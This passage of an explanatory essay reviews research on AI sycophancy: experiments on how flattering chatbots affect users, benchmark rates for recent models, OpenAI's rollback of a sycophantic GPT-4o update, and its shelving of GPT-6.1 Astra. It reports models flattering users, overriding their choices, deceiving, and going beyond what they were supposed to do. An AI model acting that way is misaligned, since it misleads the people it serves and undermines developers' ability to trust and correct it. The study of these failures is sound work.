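Models other than the withdrawn update were also sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o, on 11,587 prompts about things people had done or were considering. The models affirmed these actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to be a difference in percentage points. In 2,000 of the prompts, Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

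Cheng and colleagues then measured the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who were affirmed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger, up to 62% and 28%, when people only imagined a conflict. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after critical answers, compared with 50% after affirming ones.

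Participants nevertheless rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. Making the answers warmer or more neutral in style did not significantly change how people judged the conflict, so the agreement itself seems to have mattered. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to apologize.

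But people don't always prefer more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model ended with the right one 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% by default, and 8.7% if told to agree strongly. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the default, but ratings for strong flattery were no higher than for the default. The versions also differed in warmth, so people may have disliked the accurate one's manner rather than its disagreement. Another 198 people used the model for feedback on their emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

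### Is a flattering adviser worse than none?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence that sycophancy does less harm than people fear. In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to a chatbot.

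The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, because 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it made answers somewhat more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive people's choices further apart. When instructed to be more supportive, the chatbot favored the user's leaning in 77% of the considerations it raised, and it no longer had a significant effect on how far apart people's choices were. Users found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

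These findings are compatible with the experiments on personal conflicts because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues measured what people lose by not having a more critical adviser, since they compared affirming answers with critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared having a chatbot with having none, to see whether people would do better without one. Neth's two baselines for a proxy, the best achievable state and the starting point, differ in the same way. A biased adviser can be worse than a frank one but still better than none if it mentions something the user had overlooked. Most of the 30 decisions also involved little pride or anger, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm when identity or self-image is at stake.

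### How recent models score

Sycophancy has not clearly declined since 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models, all of which supported users' leanings more often than they opposed them. They found no significant trend among models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

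In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in 390 conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. By default, the models gave in or flattered the user in between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations. The researchers designed these conversations to provoke sycophancy, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. They used another 110 conversations to check for coldness, where a model ignored or distorted what users said about their feelings, or overrode their choices. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, was also the coldest, at 26%. The table gives failure rates for two other models under different instructions.

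| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be accurate and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | under 2% |

Putting accuracy first made both models much colder, but the instructions to be accurate and warm reduced sycophancy without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere. Still, much of the sycophancy in these models does not seem necessary for warmth.

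### Why the damage was limited

OpenAI didn't estimate how much harm the April update did in either of its accounts. The harm may have been limited because OpenAI only adjusted a model that already worked. The other reward signals still applied, so the updated model remained useful enough for trial users to like it. More training on the same rewards might have made it worse. OpenAI hasn't published how the behavior changed during training, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the kind of collapse seen in some of the image generators.

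The symptoms were also obvious enough for users to complain within days. Milder sycophancy is harder to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot for problem-solving tasks and mostly saw no difference in helpfulness or reliability. One participant believed that a statistical model with only six features could not be overfitting, or matching its training data too closely to work on new data. The less sycophantic chatbot disagreed, but the participant remained unconvinced and rated it unreliable.

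Even people who notice sycophancy may not object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9% of the user discussions it examined, while some others welcomed the validation as a kind of therapy. Developers who wait for complaints will miss many cases of sycophancy.

OpenAI had also kept the previous version and could restore it in about a day. This is close to Neth's advice to use the best available proxy and stop when things get worse, although OpenAI stopped a few days late. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and GPT-4o was still sycophantic in both later studies that tested it.

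### Stopping a model before release

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials looked good. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

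The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra probably had a commercial cost, because the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The cancellation was an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI found GPT-4o's sycophancy only after the release. But the tests could detect deception only because OpenAI had thought to look for it, and it had not tested for sycophancy in 2025. Jackson praises the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

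The April update is good evidence that a reward can include honesty and still produce less honest answers after a modest change, and that user trials can miss this. It is weak evidence about how much value would be lost under far stronger optimization, because OpenAI withdrew the model after a few days. The successful rollback is also weak evidence about systems that people could not switch off, or whose damage stayed hidden until it was too late to repair.

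The harm from a missed flaw depends heavily on whether the developer can withdraw the update. Suppose 5% of updates contain a serious flaw that release tests miss. Over 20 updates, a developer would release one flawed update on average, which might mean a few bad days for users if rollback works. If the developer could not withdraw updates, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 left a permanent flaw.
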